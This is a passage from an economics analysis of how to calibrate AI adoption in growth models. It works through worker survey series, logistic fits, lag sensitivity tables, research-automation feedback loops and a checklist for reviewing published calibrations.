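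| Workers who use generative AI at work | 40.5%, August 2026 | Extensive margin among workers | Deployed share |
| Worker–task pairs that AI helps with | About 20%, August 2025–May 2026 | Breadth of use across tasks | Tasks that AI does alone |
| Work hours spent using AI | 5.3%, August 2026 | Intensity of use, averaged over all workers | Work by unattended agents |
| Work hours saved | 2.1%, August 2026 | Rough deployed share | Measured growth in output |
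| Executives' own use | 1.5 hours a week, November 2025–January 2026 | Use by senior managers | Use by their staff |
| Payments through Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | Timing of purchases by firms like Ramp's customers | Adoption by all firms |
| Chat logs | No adoption rate | Mix of tasks among a product's users | Share of workers who use AI |
| User counts | Over 300 million a week for ChatGPT, December 2024 | Worldwide reach of one product | Use at work in one country |

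## Turning survey answers into speed, ceiling and depth of use

Between November 2024 and November 2025, the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31.0% to 40.7%. Adoption curves with different ceilings and speeds fit both figures exactly. If every worker will eventually use it, the speed is k = 0.42 and the 10–90 time is about ten years. If use levels off at 45%, the speed is k = 1.45 and the 10–90 time is three years.

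A modeler can also overestimate k by pairing the 41% for late 2025 with another figure for late 2024, about 26%. Allen's table shows that 26% is the share who had used generative AI in the previous week, while 41% is the share who used it at all. Pairing them raises k from 0.42 to 0.65 with a ceiling of 100%, and from 1.45 to 1.9 with a ceiling of 45%.

### The worker series so far

The Real-Time Population Survey now has nine quarterly readings. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* supplies the first column up to May 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* supplies the second, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* supplies the third. The last row comes from Harvard University's tracker.

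| Survey | Workers using it for their job | Adults using it for anything | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | 44.6% | – |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 46.3% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 48.0% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 51.9% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 57.9% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% | 2.2% |
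| August 2026 | 40.5% | 60.8% | 2.1% |

The May 2026 reading makes a ceiling of 45% hard to defend. The August reading, 4.7 points lower, seems to bring it back. (The 44% in the tracker's comparison with personal computers lies between the February and May readings, so it adds nothing to the fit.)

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The standard error of a change between two waves is about 1.2 points, or 1.7 if weighting doubles the variance, and the fall is about three to four times the standard error.

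A plateau since late 2025 doesn't fit well either. The last four readings should then stay close to their average of 42.5%, but May is 2.7 points above it and August is 2.0 points below. Use for any purpose fell by only one point, which is within sampling error. The share of work hours spent using AI fell from 6.3% to 5.3%, proportionally more than the number of users, whereas it should have fallen proportionally less if only casual users had stopped.

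The most likely cause of the low August 2026 figure is a change in who answered, though one wave isn't enough to confirm it. There is no sign that the question changed, since the published series has the same wording for every wave through May and the tracker lists no change in August. There is also no consistent seasonal pattern, as August was high in 2024, on trend in 2025 and low in 2026. Estimates for smaller groups swing even more. Bick and colleagues report that use among construction workers fell from 51% to 44% between February and May 2026, while the national figure rose.

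The August reading should therefore stay in the fit, but with a larger margin of error. A standard error of two points per wave, instead of the 0.8 that sample size implies, allows for shifts in the panel.

### One slope, many curves

The next table shows logistic curves fitted to the worker series under four ceilings, using the log-odds method from the chapter on older technologies. Each pair of figures gives the result without and then with the August 2026 reading.

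| Ceiling | k | 10–90 time | Workers using AI in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98, 0.76 | 4.5, 5.8 years | 50%, 50% |
| 60% | 0.60, 0.48 | 7.3, 9.2 years | 58%, 57% |
| 80% | 0.41, 0.33 | 10.6, 13.2 years | 70%, 66% |
| 100% | 0.35, 0.28 | 12.6, 15.6 years | 78%, 71% |

One odd wave lowers the speed by about a fifth. Changing the ceiling from 100% to 50% nearly triples it.

The reason is that two years of data in the middle of a curve determine little more than a level and a slope. On a logistic curve the slope is k·a·(1 − a/K), so

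k = slope / [a(1 − a/K)]

With all nine readings, average use is 37.7% and the slope is 6.6 points a year. A ceiling of 100% makes the denominator 0.235 and k = 0.28. A ceiling of 60% makes it 0.140 and k = 0.47. Only the bend in the curve could show which ceiling is right, and the bend is far smaller than the survey error. The four curves typically miss the readings up to May 2026 by 1.4 to 2 points. The higher ceilings fit slightly better, mostly because the first reading is strangely high.

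None of these curves fits the period before August 2024. Worker use rose from roughly zero to 33% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then by only 12 points in the next 21 months. With a ceiling of 100%, k is 2.2 for the first period, if 1% of workers were using generative AI at the release, and 0.3 for the second. Gallup's longer series is consistent with this slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that Gallup's figure, which includes people who use AI only a few times a year, rose from 21% in the second quarter of 2023 to 50% in the first quarter of 2026. With the same ceiling, that gives k = 0.48, which is between the values for the two periods.

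A modeler who starts a logistic curve at ChatGPT's release will get the recent speed badly wrong. Starting from the observed level in 2026 and using the recent slope gives a better forecast.

Differences between occupations help somewhat in estimating the ceiling. Bick and colleagues estimate that 72% of managers used AI in May 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, so the ceiling for managers must be well above the national average. Exposure scores are a poor substitute for this data. In their summary of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues report that 17% of medical secretaries use AI, against a predicted 61%, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers do, about twice the predicted rate. Medical secretaries may catch up if privacy rules change, and the laundry workers' rate shows that people find uses not reflected in the scores. For the ceiling across all workers to be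 50%, use in most occupations would have to stop growing near its present level.

### Borrowing strength from older technologies

Before looking at the AI surveys, a modeler can use the historical record to decide which speeds and ceilings are plausible. Statisticians call this a prior. The modeler then gives more weight to combinations of speed and ceiling that fit the surveys and less to those that don't.

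A simple version has four steps:

1. Give ceilings of 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% a probability of 25% each.
2. Give k a median of 0.25 and a 95% chance of lying between 0.06 and 1.0. This range covers every speed fitted earlier for factory motors, office computers and the internet at work.
3. Compare each combination of speed, ceiling and midpoint with the nine surveys, assuming a standard error of two points per wave.
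4. Weight each combination by its prior probability times its fit, and report the range of forecasts.

After these steps, the probabilities of the four ceilings are about 12%, 25%, 31% and 32%. The median k is 0.35, with a 90% range of 0.24 to 0.72. The median forecast for use among workers in August 2030 is 65%, with a 90% range of roughly 50% to 75%.

All the ceilings fit the surveys almost equally well, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2 to 1 between the best and the worst. Almost all of the change in their probabilities comes from the prior on speed. A ceiling of 50% becomes less probable because it requires a k of about 0.7, which is faster than any of those older technologies.

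Perversely, expecting slower adoption therefore leads a modeler to forecast higher adoption in the long run. If the modeler thinks AI will spread as slowly as motors and computers did, and lowers the prior median for k from 0.25 to 0.14, the low ceilings look even less likely and the average ceiling rises from 78% to 83%.

The prior should draw speed and ceiling as pairs from the same historical fit rather than independently, because each estimate of the speed, k, depends on the ceiling used to fit it. With so few technologies to draw from, the modeler should also widen the prior around these pairs and show how the forecast changes when each technology is left out.

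### A backtest on office computers

The way to find out whether such a forecast deserves any trust is to run it on a technology whose later path we know. The American record of computers at work suits this well, because it also began when about a quarter of workers were users. The first three readings are about 26% of workers in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 46% in 1993. A forecaster in 1993 who fitted curves to those would have made these predictions for 2003, when the actual figure was 55.5%:

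| Ceiling | Forecast for 2003 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −6 points |
| 60% | 57% | +1 point |
| 80% | 65% | +9 points |
| 100% | 70% | +14 points |

Choosing the ceiling by best fit would have produced the worst forecast. The curve with a 100% ceiling matched all three early readings to within about 0.2 points, while the curve with a 60% ceiling missed one of them by 0.8. That difference is too small to mean much, since the 1984 and 1993 figures are estimates.

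A forecast based on historical precedent would also have been wrong. The obvious precedent in 1993 was factory electrification, with k of 0.14–0.16 and a ceiling of 90–100%. Starting from the 46% of workers who used computers in 1993, those values predict 75–78% in 2003, which is about 20 points too high. The speed was about right for computers, but the ceiling was far too high.

The forecasts ranged from 50% to 70%, which included the later figure of 55.5%, so the range did better than any single forecast chosen in advance. This modestly supports reporting a range. A proper test would repeat the exercise for many technologies, using only the data and precedents available at each date, and count how often the later figures fall inside the 90% range. If only 60% of them do, the range is too narrow and the AI forecast needs a wider one.

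### From users to work

A growth model's main input is the share of work that AI does, which even a perfect forecast of the number of users wouldn't provide. Modelers can estimate this share step by step from the August 2026 survey.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for their job | – | 40.5% of workers |
| Share of their hours spent using it | 0.13 | 5.3% of work hours |
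| Extra work done per hour of use | 0.40 | Work equal to 2.1% of hours |
| Share of saved time that goes back into work | 0.5 to 1 (assumed) | 1.0–2.1% more labor input |
| Labor's share of income | 0.6 | 0.6–1.3% more output |

The third factor has some support from an earlier wave. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports Bick and colleagues' estimate that workers were 33% more productive per hour of using generative AI, close to the 40% implied here. The fourth factor is a pure assumption, because the survey has no question about what people did with the time.

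Suppose a modeler skips the chain and enters 40.5% of workers as 40.5% of tasks. If AI does those tasks without human help, the same output needs only 59.5% of the labor, and output per hour rises by 68%. With labor's share at 60%, the model's economy produces 37% more than it would without AI, compared with 1.3% at the top of the chain. An error of that size should be obvious in the starting year, but it is easier to miss if the modeler rescales output to match actual GDP. The model then starts at the correct level of output but has already used up much of the growth that AI could bring.

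#### Is use getting deeper?

Dividing the hours saved by the share of users gives a rough measure of depth. It was 4.5% of a user's working time in November 2024, 4.8% in May 2026 and 5.2% in August. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* concludes from the same survey that existing users are using AI more heavily, but average hours of use per user rose only from about 13% of working time to 14% between late 2024 and May 2026. Almost nine-tenths of the growth in time saved over that period came from additional users.

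The survey could be missing a real increase for two reasons. New users probably begin with light use, which pulls down the average even if experienced users do more each quarter. The survey also records time saved in brackets, and Bick and colleagues describe the highest as more than four additional hours, so someone whose weekly saving goes from five hours to fifteen stays in the same bracket. This limit will matter more as AI gets better at long tasks.

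Time saved is still so far below any plausible ceiling that the choice of ceiling hardly affects the fitted speed, k, which is an advantage over calibrating to the share of users. Whether AI could eventually save 20% or 40% of work hours, k is about 0.30 using readings through May 2026 and about 0.25 if August is included. That is roughly twice the speed of factory motors and office computers over their main decades of growth.

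Extending that speed for long would be risky, because AI's time savings are now at the same early stage as factory motors were in the 1890s. Motors went from 0.3% to 4.8% of American factory power that decade, and the log-odds of their share also rose by 0.29 a year. Extending that pace would have predicted a share of 95% in 1919, but the actual share was 53%.

### From finished work to finished products

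Time saved on a task also isn't the same as more output from a firm. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck would produce numbers like these. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, review, testing and decisions take as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time, so a team can make 1.3 times as many. Even instant coding would allow only 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many. This example illustrates the mechanism, but the study's results could have other causes, such as developers using AI to write code that nobody needed to release.

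Releases are a better guide for a growth model than coding activity, though even they may overstate the gain if customers don't want the extra software. Calibrating output to activity would overstate the increase in releases by up to six times. The hours workers report saving can also overstate the gain, since a faster draft adds nothing to output while it waits for a manager to approve it. The gap between activity and output could close quickly as AI takes on review and testing too, so the pass-through should be a variable that can rise rather than a fixed discount.

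### When a second curve starts before the first levels off

The surveys mostly measure people using chat assistants. Autonomous agents, which carry out a series of steps and return finished work, are in practice a different product because they need access to a firm's systems, someone responsible for their mistakes and often a new way of organizing the job. Their adoption can begin while chat use is still growing, and its speed and ceiling can be different.

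The simplest way to represent this is to add two logistic curves:

a(t) = K₁/(1 + exp(−k₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + exp(−k₂(t − t₂)))

In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) models a single firm's path as three such waves, each with its own speed and midpoint. He makes the third wave 30% less steep than the second because tests of AI agents had shown limited autonomy. The test he cites is from 2024, when agents were much weaker, so the reduction now needs a better reason, which might be the cost of reorganizing work.

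Suppose that chat assistants can save at most 3% of work hours. A curve with k₁ = 0.72 and a midpoint in early 2025 then fits the time savings measured in November 2024 and May 2026. Suppose also that agents could eventually save another 20%, with k₂ = 0.5 and a midpoint at the start of 2034. At the start of 2030, chat assistants save 2.9% of hours and agents save 2.4%. Five years later, they save 3.0% and 12.4%. Someone who fitted only the first curve would see growth slowing, conclude that AI was almost fully adopted, and forecast savings of 3.0% for 2035, about a fifth of the combined 15.4%.

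A single curve can still work if its ceiling includes the work agents will do. With a ceiling of 23%, one curve through the same two surveys gives 5.6% for 2030 and 13.9% for 2035, close to the totals from two curves. It is a serious error, though, to treat the level at which one product's use flattens as the ceiling for the whole technology. Separate curves add three parameters and are justified only when there are data to set them. The worker survey now largely misses agents that run unattended. Until a survey counts their work, a modeler should treat the second curve as a scenario and vary its midpoint by several years.

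### Two published choices of speed

Two papers from 2026 set precise-looking parameters on little evidence. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) estimate occupations' exposure to AI agents in five American technology regions by multiplying measures of AI's ability by a logistic adoption curve. For the San Francisco Bay Area, they choose k = 0.85, a ceiling of 92% and a midpoint in early 2024.

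They place 0.85 between two bounds. The lower, 0.25, comes from fitting a curve to nine years of McKinsey's survey of firms using AI of any kind. The upper, 2.1, comes from a projection by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications containing AI agents would grow eightfold in a year. That projection doesn't measure how many firms use the agents, since an application can contain one that nobody has switched on. The bounds differ by a factor of about eight, and neither gives a reason to choose 0.85 over, say, 0.5.

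A third source, the share of job postings that mention AI, gives a speed of only 0.13. Gupta and Kumar reasonably object that it tracks demand for AI workers, not the use of agents. They say their stress test covers the gap between 0.85 and 0.13, but the slowest speed they try is 0.40 for the Bay Area and 0.23 for any region. Even within that range, the share of Bay Area occupations at moderate risk in 2027 rises from 2.5% with k = 0.40 to 71% with 0.85 and 87% with 1.20. The ranking of regions holds under these changes and is the result most worth keeping.

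The midpoint may be a bigger problem than the speed. The stress test holds the midpoint fixed, so every version of the Bay Area curve puts agent adoption at 46% in early 2024, and the main version reaches 62% by early 2025. But in February 2025 only a third of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, and it saved 1.6% of work hours. The Bay Area is ahead of the country, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Gupta and Kumar support the early date with a McKinsey finding that 62% of firms were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. Only 23% were scaling them up, which is closer to what is needed to model displaced work.

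*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* sets the speed at 2.0 and the ceiling at 80% for a logistic curve that tracks automated tasks, not users. It cites earlier research on firms' use of AI for the ceiling, but the only source it lists for the speed is the phrase "Enterprise adoption lag". At a speed of 2.0, automation takes 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. That resembles the first burst of chatbot use after ChatGPT's release, when workers could start without their employer changing anything.

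The paper is a stress test of a financial crisis, so it can reasonably include an extreme adoption speed. But it also uses 2.0 in its baseline scenario, which is supposed to resemble the gradual changes of the past, and its three main scenarios vary how fast AI improves but not how fast firms adopt it. At the paper's middle setting, AI eventually does 48% of all tasks. Starting from the 2.1% of work hours that AI saved in August 2026, AI reaches 90% of that ceiling in early 2029 at a speed of 2.0, and in 2044 at a speed of 0.30, the k fitted to time savings.

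## A full calibration and its sensitivity

Suppose AI could do 10% of work tasks in 2026 and 60% in 2036, and that it actually does 5% in 2026. If firms take three years on average to start using AI for a task after it becomes able to do it, AI does 45% of all tasks in 2036. The share falls to 32% with an average lag of seven years and 21% with a lag of fifteen. If AI cuts the cost of each task it does by 25%, it adds about 1.0, 0.7 or 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade, respectively.

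### From an average wait to a growth rate

The calibration uses partial adjustment, in which AI takes over a fixed fraction λ of the waiting tasks each year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. It needs four other inputs: the automatable share at the start and at the end, the deployed share at the start, and the cost saving.

The starting automatable share of 10% is close to Arnon's estimate of the share of American GDP that generative AI can profitably affect now. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from 14% of tasks in mid-2026. It counts 62% of American workers in cognitive occupations, so the calibration's automatable share of 60% in 2036 means that AI can do nearly all office work and almost no physical work. The calibration's share passes 27.5% at the start of 2030, between the 20% in the paper's "modest" scenario and the 30% in its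 "substantial" scenario.

The other two inputs come from the worker survey. For every 100 hours that Americans worked in August 2026, they spent 5.3 using generative AI and saved another 2.1, according to Harvard University's tracker. The work done in those 5.3 hours would have taken 7.4 hours without AI, so AI helped with about 7% of all work and shortened that work by 28%. The calibration uses lower values, 5% and 25%, because people may overstate what a tool does for them.

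The deployed share here covers all work done with AI's help. The 2.1% used in its place earlier is already a saving, so applying the 25% to it would reduce the gain twice.

With an average wait of seven years, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The adjustment rate is λ = 1/7 = 0.143, and the automatable share f rises by b = 0.05 a year.
2. Deployment would eventually settle at a distance b/λ = 0.35 below f.
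3. It starts only 0.05 below f, and the difference of 0.30 fades in proportion to exp(−t/7). The deployed share is therefore a(t) = f(t) − 0.35 + 0.30·exp(−t/7).
4. In 2036, a = 0.60 − 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.32.
5. The deployed share has risen by 0.27, and 25% of that is 6.8% more output from the same inputs, or 0.68 points a year.

| Average wait | λ | Deployed share in 2031 | Deployed share in 2036 | Added to growth, 2026–2036 average | Added to growth in 2036 |
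|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.333 | 22% | 45% | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 7 years | 0.143 | 15% | 32% | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 15 years | 0.067 | 10% | 21% | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

Without any delay, AI would do 60% of tasks in 2036 and add about 1.4 points a year.

These figures assume that AI saves 25% of the whole cost of a task. If it saves 25% of only the labor cost, as in the studies Arnon draws on, multiplying the figures by labor's share of income, about 0.6, gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points. The figures are also for total factor productivity, and GDP can rise by more because firms buy extra capital to run the AI. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, productivity is 3.1% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher.

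### Where the three waits come from

An average wait of 15 years is close to the 12 to 14 years implied by the λ of 0.07–0.08 for factory motors and office computers. It gives a 10–90 time of 33 years, close to the 31 years fitted to both technologies.

Two weaker arguments support a wait of seven years. First, the time American workers save with AI has been growing at a logistic speed of 0.25–0.30, which corresponds to a wait of seven or eight years, but the data cover less than two years. Second, AI may soon do the technical part of reorganizing work almost instantly. This would halve the historical wait if the technical part accounts for half of it, but nobody has measured that share.

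A three-year wait fits uses that need little reorganization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants spread among software developers in one to four years. If the wait averaged three years across the whole economy, firms would have to reorganize their work four or five times as fast as they did for motors and computers.

We can convert Korinek and colleagues' scenarios into the same unit for comparison. They multiply the share of tasks AI affects by a diffusion share, the fraction of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. The diffusion share starts at 10% in mid-2026 and reaches 20%, 40% or 60% by 2030, depending on the scenario. Partial adjustment reproduces those figures with average waits of about 20, 5 and 2 years. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers imply a wait of about four and a half years.

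The "modest" scenario looks slow on this scale, but its logistic speed is 0.23, faster than that of motors or computers. The two measures differ because a logistic curve starts slowly and partial adjustment doesn't. Anyone who calls a scenario slow or fast should therefore say which form they used.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values, which give 0.68 points a year.

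| Input and central value | Alternatives | Points added to yearly growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable share in 2036: 60% | 15% or 90% | 0.15 or 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Cost saving: 25% | 15% or 40% | 0.41 or 1.09 | 0.68 |
| Average wait: 7 years | 15 or 3 years | 0.40 or 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Timing of the rise to 60%: even | All after 2031 or all before | 0.45 or 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Automatable tasks that firms ever hand over: 100% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
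| Deployed share in 2026: 5% | 7% or 2% | 0.64 or 0.74 | 0.10 |

The ranking of the parameters depends on the ranges chosen for them. Arnon expects the share of GDP that AI can profitably affect to reach only 15% in two decades, and a share of 90% would require robots that do most physical work. For the cost saving, the low value of 15% is a 25% saving on labor cost multiplied by labor's share, and the high value of 40% is the saving on labor that he eventually expects. The individual trials he lists found savings from about 10% to 55%, and the cost saving would rank first if the range used those extremes. The 60% ceiling is the one that fitted office computers.

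The ranking roughly agrees with the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), which traces the sharpest disagreements among forecasts to the share of tasks, adoption and complementary investment.

The wait matters most when AI improves quickly. Lengthening it from three years to fifteen lowers annual growth by 0.11 percentage points if the automatable share reaches only 15%, and by 0.94 points if it reaches 90%. The timing of progress matters only because of the wait. If adoption were instant, the economy would be in the same place in 2036 whether the automatable share rose to 60% early or late.

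Over longer periods the wait matters less, because it postpones gains without removing them. If the automatable share stays at 60% after 2036, AI adds 0.35 points a year over the following decade with a three-year wait and 0.48 with a fifteen-year wait, because the slow adopters still have most of their gains to come. The thirty-year averages differ by only 0.09 points. A modeler forecasting 2060 can therefore focus on estimating the automatable share rather than the wait.

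Changing one input at a time also ignores the possibility that inputs move together. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can wait, run a pilot or deploy AI immediately. Faster expected progress can make the firm commit later, because a system built around today's models may quickly become outdated. The effect is weaker for modular systems that can incorporate new models, and above a certain degree of modularity, immediate deployment is best.

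If fast progress lengthens the wait, the two effects on growth nearly cancel. An automatable share of 90% with a fifteen-year wait gives 0.60 points a year, and a share of 30% with a three-year wait gives 0.48. If fast progress comes with fast adoption, as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the range is 0.20 to 1.54 points. Whether a larger share comes with a longer or shorter wait can therefore matter more than the exact value of either.

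### When output pays for better AI

So far the automatable share has followed a fixed path. In many growth models it depends on investment, which depends on output, so slow adoption also slows the improvement of AI. A simple version is

df/dt = 0.03 + 0.1a

Here the automatable share rises by 3 percentage points a year regardless of use, and the money AI earns funds further progress in proportion to the deployed share. The starting values are the same as before.

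| Average wait | Automatable share in 2036 | Deployed share in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 61% | 43% |
| 7 years | 54% | 28% |
| 15 years | 50% | 18% |

The longest adoption lag now lowers capability by 11 points, in addition to delaying its use. A multiplier on final output would not include this loss of capability.

The 0.1 in this equation is illustrative, and the right value depends on whether AI spending follows GDP or AI revenue. In Epoch AI's GATE model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 15 percentage points to the automatable share. If AI spending were a fixed share of GDP, a 10% larger economy would buy 10% more compute, which adds only 0.6 points. If spending followed AI revenue, an economy where AI does 45% of tasks might spend 2.2 times as much as one where it does 21%, which adds about five points. Feedback through GDP is therefore weak until AI has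 made the economy several times larger, while feedback through AI revenue can matter within a decade.

Investors can also spend before the revenue arrives. GATE assumes a forward-looking planner, and Potlogea and Ho report that its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. Adding a delay would reduce that figure, because the benefits would come later.

If a benefit begins after a wait with rate λ and investors discount the future at rate r, its value falls to roughly λ/(λ + r) of what it would be with no wait. With r = 5%, the waits of 3, 7 and 15 years leave 87%, 74% and 57% of the value. Even the longest wait removes less than half, so slow adoption by itself probably can't explain why actual investment is so far below $25 trillion. The loss would be larger in an economy growing as fast as GATE's, however, because the discount rate would be higher.

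#### The loop inside AI companies

AI can also speed up its own development without first being adopted by the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback loop. Once AI can do AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a law firm taking fifteen years to trust AI with contracts, doesn't slow this loop.

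Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, progress would accelerate once that research is fully automated, and much more advanced systems could follow within months without additional computing power. The delays that could prevent this are inside AI companies. For example, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a thousand extra researchers may not help much.

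*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with the loop through output. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity (a date at which modeled growth becomes infinite) within six years. An economy-wide adoption lag of fifteen years is hardly an obstacle to automation as low as 5%.

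The economy-wide wait still matters if the companies need more chips, because they have to pay for them. A modeler should leave this wait out of the loop if they believe software research alone can sustain it. If they believe research also needs growing amounts of hardware, they should make hardware spending depend on revenue, and therefore on the deployed share.

### Separate waits for research, offices and physical work

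Modeling a separate adoption lag for each kind of work requires a separate partial-adjustment equation for each. In the example below, the shares of jobs follow Korinek and colleagues, and the automatable shares are assumptions that average to the 10% and 60% used above. AI starts out doing 25% of AI research, 8% of other office work and no physical work.

| Kind of work | Share of jobs | Automatable share, 2026 to 2036 | Average wait | Deployed share in 2036 |
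|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Negligible | 30% to 100% | 1 year | 93% |
| Other office work | 62% | 15% to 85% | 7 years | 46% |
| Physical work | 38% | 2% to 19% | 15 years | 6% |

For the whole economy, this gives a deployed share of 31%, compared with 32% for a single seven-year wait. The extra equations are hardly worth including if the modeler only needs total output over ten years. They matter for questions about which workers AI affects, and a great deal for research.

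With a seven-year wait, AI would do 62% of AI research in 2036, compared with 93% with a one-year wait. If AI's part takes almost no time and people do the rest at today's pace, the speed of research depends on the share left to people. That share is 38% with the seven-year wait, which makes research about 2.6 times as fast, and 7% with the one-year wait, which makes it about 14 times as fast.

The waits in the table are judgments. I set the wait for AI companies' own staff at one year because they face the fewest obstacles, and one year matches the deadline in Davidson's 2023 definition of work that AI could "readily" automate. Automating physical work requires companies to buy and install equipment, as they did with factory motors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found very aggressive adoption among technology companies and slow but accelerating adoption among the others, which gives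 some support for using different waits even within office work.

Recent models mostly separate kinds of work by what AI can do in each, and less often by how long adoption takes. Korinek and colleagues give all cognitive work a single diffusion curve and leave physical work outside AI's reach until 2030. Research has no curve of its own in their model. It gets a share of GDP, so AI speeds it up only by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030, which they call a likely lower bound.

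In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Those times mark when there is enough computing power for the work, so they belong in the automatable share. They depend on computing power growing by only 22% a year. If it doubled every year, they would fall to about 3 and 27 years. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* also has an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and studies how easily the output of one can substitute for the output of the other. When the two are complements, further AI eventually adds little to wages.

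*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) instead varies the strength of the feedback loop. It predicts that automation will feed back into new knowledge and new tasks more strongly in firms built around AI than in others. Davidson and colleagues come closest to modeling separate adoption lags, because they can set automation to 100% for software research and 5% for everything else, but a modeler would still have to supply the dates.

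### Published paths against the surveys of late 2026

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD projected that between 30% and about 60% of American firms would use AI in core business functions by 2034. The closest survey measure is the Census Bureau's older question, which asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. According to Tabarrok, about 5% of firms said yes in early 2024 and about 10% in late 2025. A logistic curve that starts at 5% in early 2024 and reaches 30% in 2034 would be at 7% in late 2025, and one that reaches about 60% would be at 9%. Reported adoption was therefore slightly ahead of the faster projection.

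The OECD's slow and fast paths give adoption rates of 9% and 12% for late 2026. Kent Applied reports the latest Census rate as 24.6%, but that rate comes from a newer, broader survey question. Adjusting for the jump that followed the change in wording gives about 14%, though the jump varied so much between industries that the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 17%. Both paths also assume that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If only 70% ever do, the fast path gives 14% for late 2026. Adoption by firms is therefore close to the fast path and probably above the slow one. Comparing the unadjusted 24.6% with the fast path would suggest that firms had already reached the level expected for mid-2029.

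Penn Wharton's path should be compared with the share of workers who use generative AI, because most of the curves it is based on measure adoption by workers. The earlier technologies in Arnon's analysis took about ten years to reach 40–50% of workers. Generative AI reached that range in less than four, so it is about six years ahead by this measure.

Moving Arnon's whole forecast forward by six years would be a mistake, because it would put his peak contribution of 0.2 points in 2026 instead of 2032 based on a survey in which many users open a chatbot only occasionally. His forecasts for 2025 and 2026 do look low. They add up to less than 0.1% of output, while the time workers say they save would be worth 0.6–1.3% if at least half of it went back into work. Nobody has measured whether it does, so the surveys justify testing a faster path but don't prove the original one wrong.

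Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026, so only their starting point can be checked. They set diffusion at 10% after looking at the Census survey of firms. Multiplying that by the 14% of tasks affected and by the gain per task implies AI saves 0.4–0.6% of labor costs. Workers report saving 2.1% of their hours, which is three to five times as large a share.

### The same delay in two places

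Part of that gap may come from counting slow adoption twice. Korinek and colleagues measure the share of tasks AI affects from actual conversations with Claude, which leaves out tasks that AI could do but few people give it. They then multiply that share by the diffusion share to account for limited use. They describe the 14% as conservative. A measure of what AI can do, such as an exposure score, would suit a modeler who wants the automatable share better.

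Adding a payoff interval can cause a larger error. In the central calibration, firms get the saving as soon as they hand a task to AI, because the seven years already include the reorganization. Adding a five-year delay before productivity responds would cut AI's contribution from 0.7 percentage points a year to 0.2.

Arnon's forecast is harder to judge because it combines his figure for the share of tasks worth automating, 23%, with an adoption rate based on technologies such as the PC. Some workers never used a PC because it would not have helped them, and the 23% already excludes tasks not worth automating. An adoption curve that levels off at 60% of workers would therefore count this limit twice. Arnon expects production to absorb AI almost fully within fifteen years, which suggests that he avoided this by scaling the curve to end near 100% of worthwhile tasks.

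### A checklist for someone else's calibration

1. Which interval does the lag cover? Find the events at both ends. A lag that ends when a technology arrives in a country can't supply λ or k.
2. Which unit does the adoption rate count? In the second half of 2026, about 25% of American firms and 40% of workers used AI, and it helped with about 7% of work. The model's variable should match one of these, or the modeler should show the conversion.
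3. When does the clock start? Read the model's adoption rate for 2026 and compare it with a survey. A curve with the wrong launch date usually fails this test immediately.
4. Which country does the number describe? Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives a fixed lag between frontier and other economies from the falling cost of automation. For example, if wages elsewhere are a fifth of the leader's and automation gets half as expensive every two years, machines undercut local workers about 4.6 years later. A lag of that kind belongs between countries and should not slow the leader.
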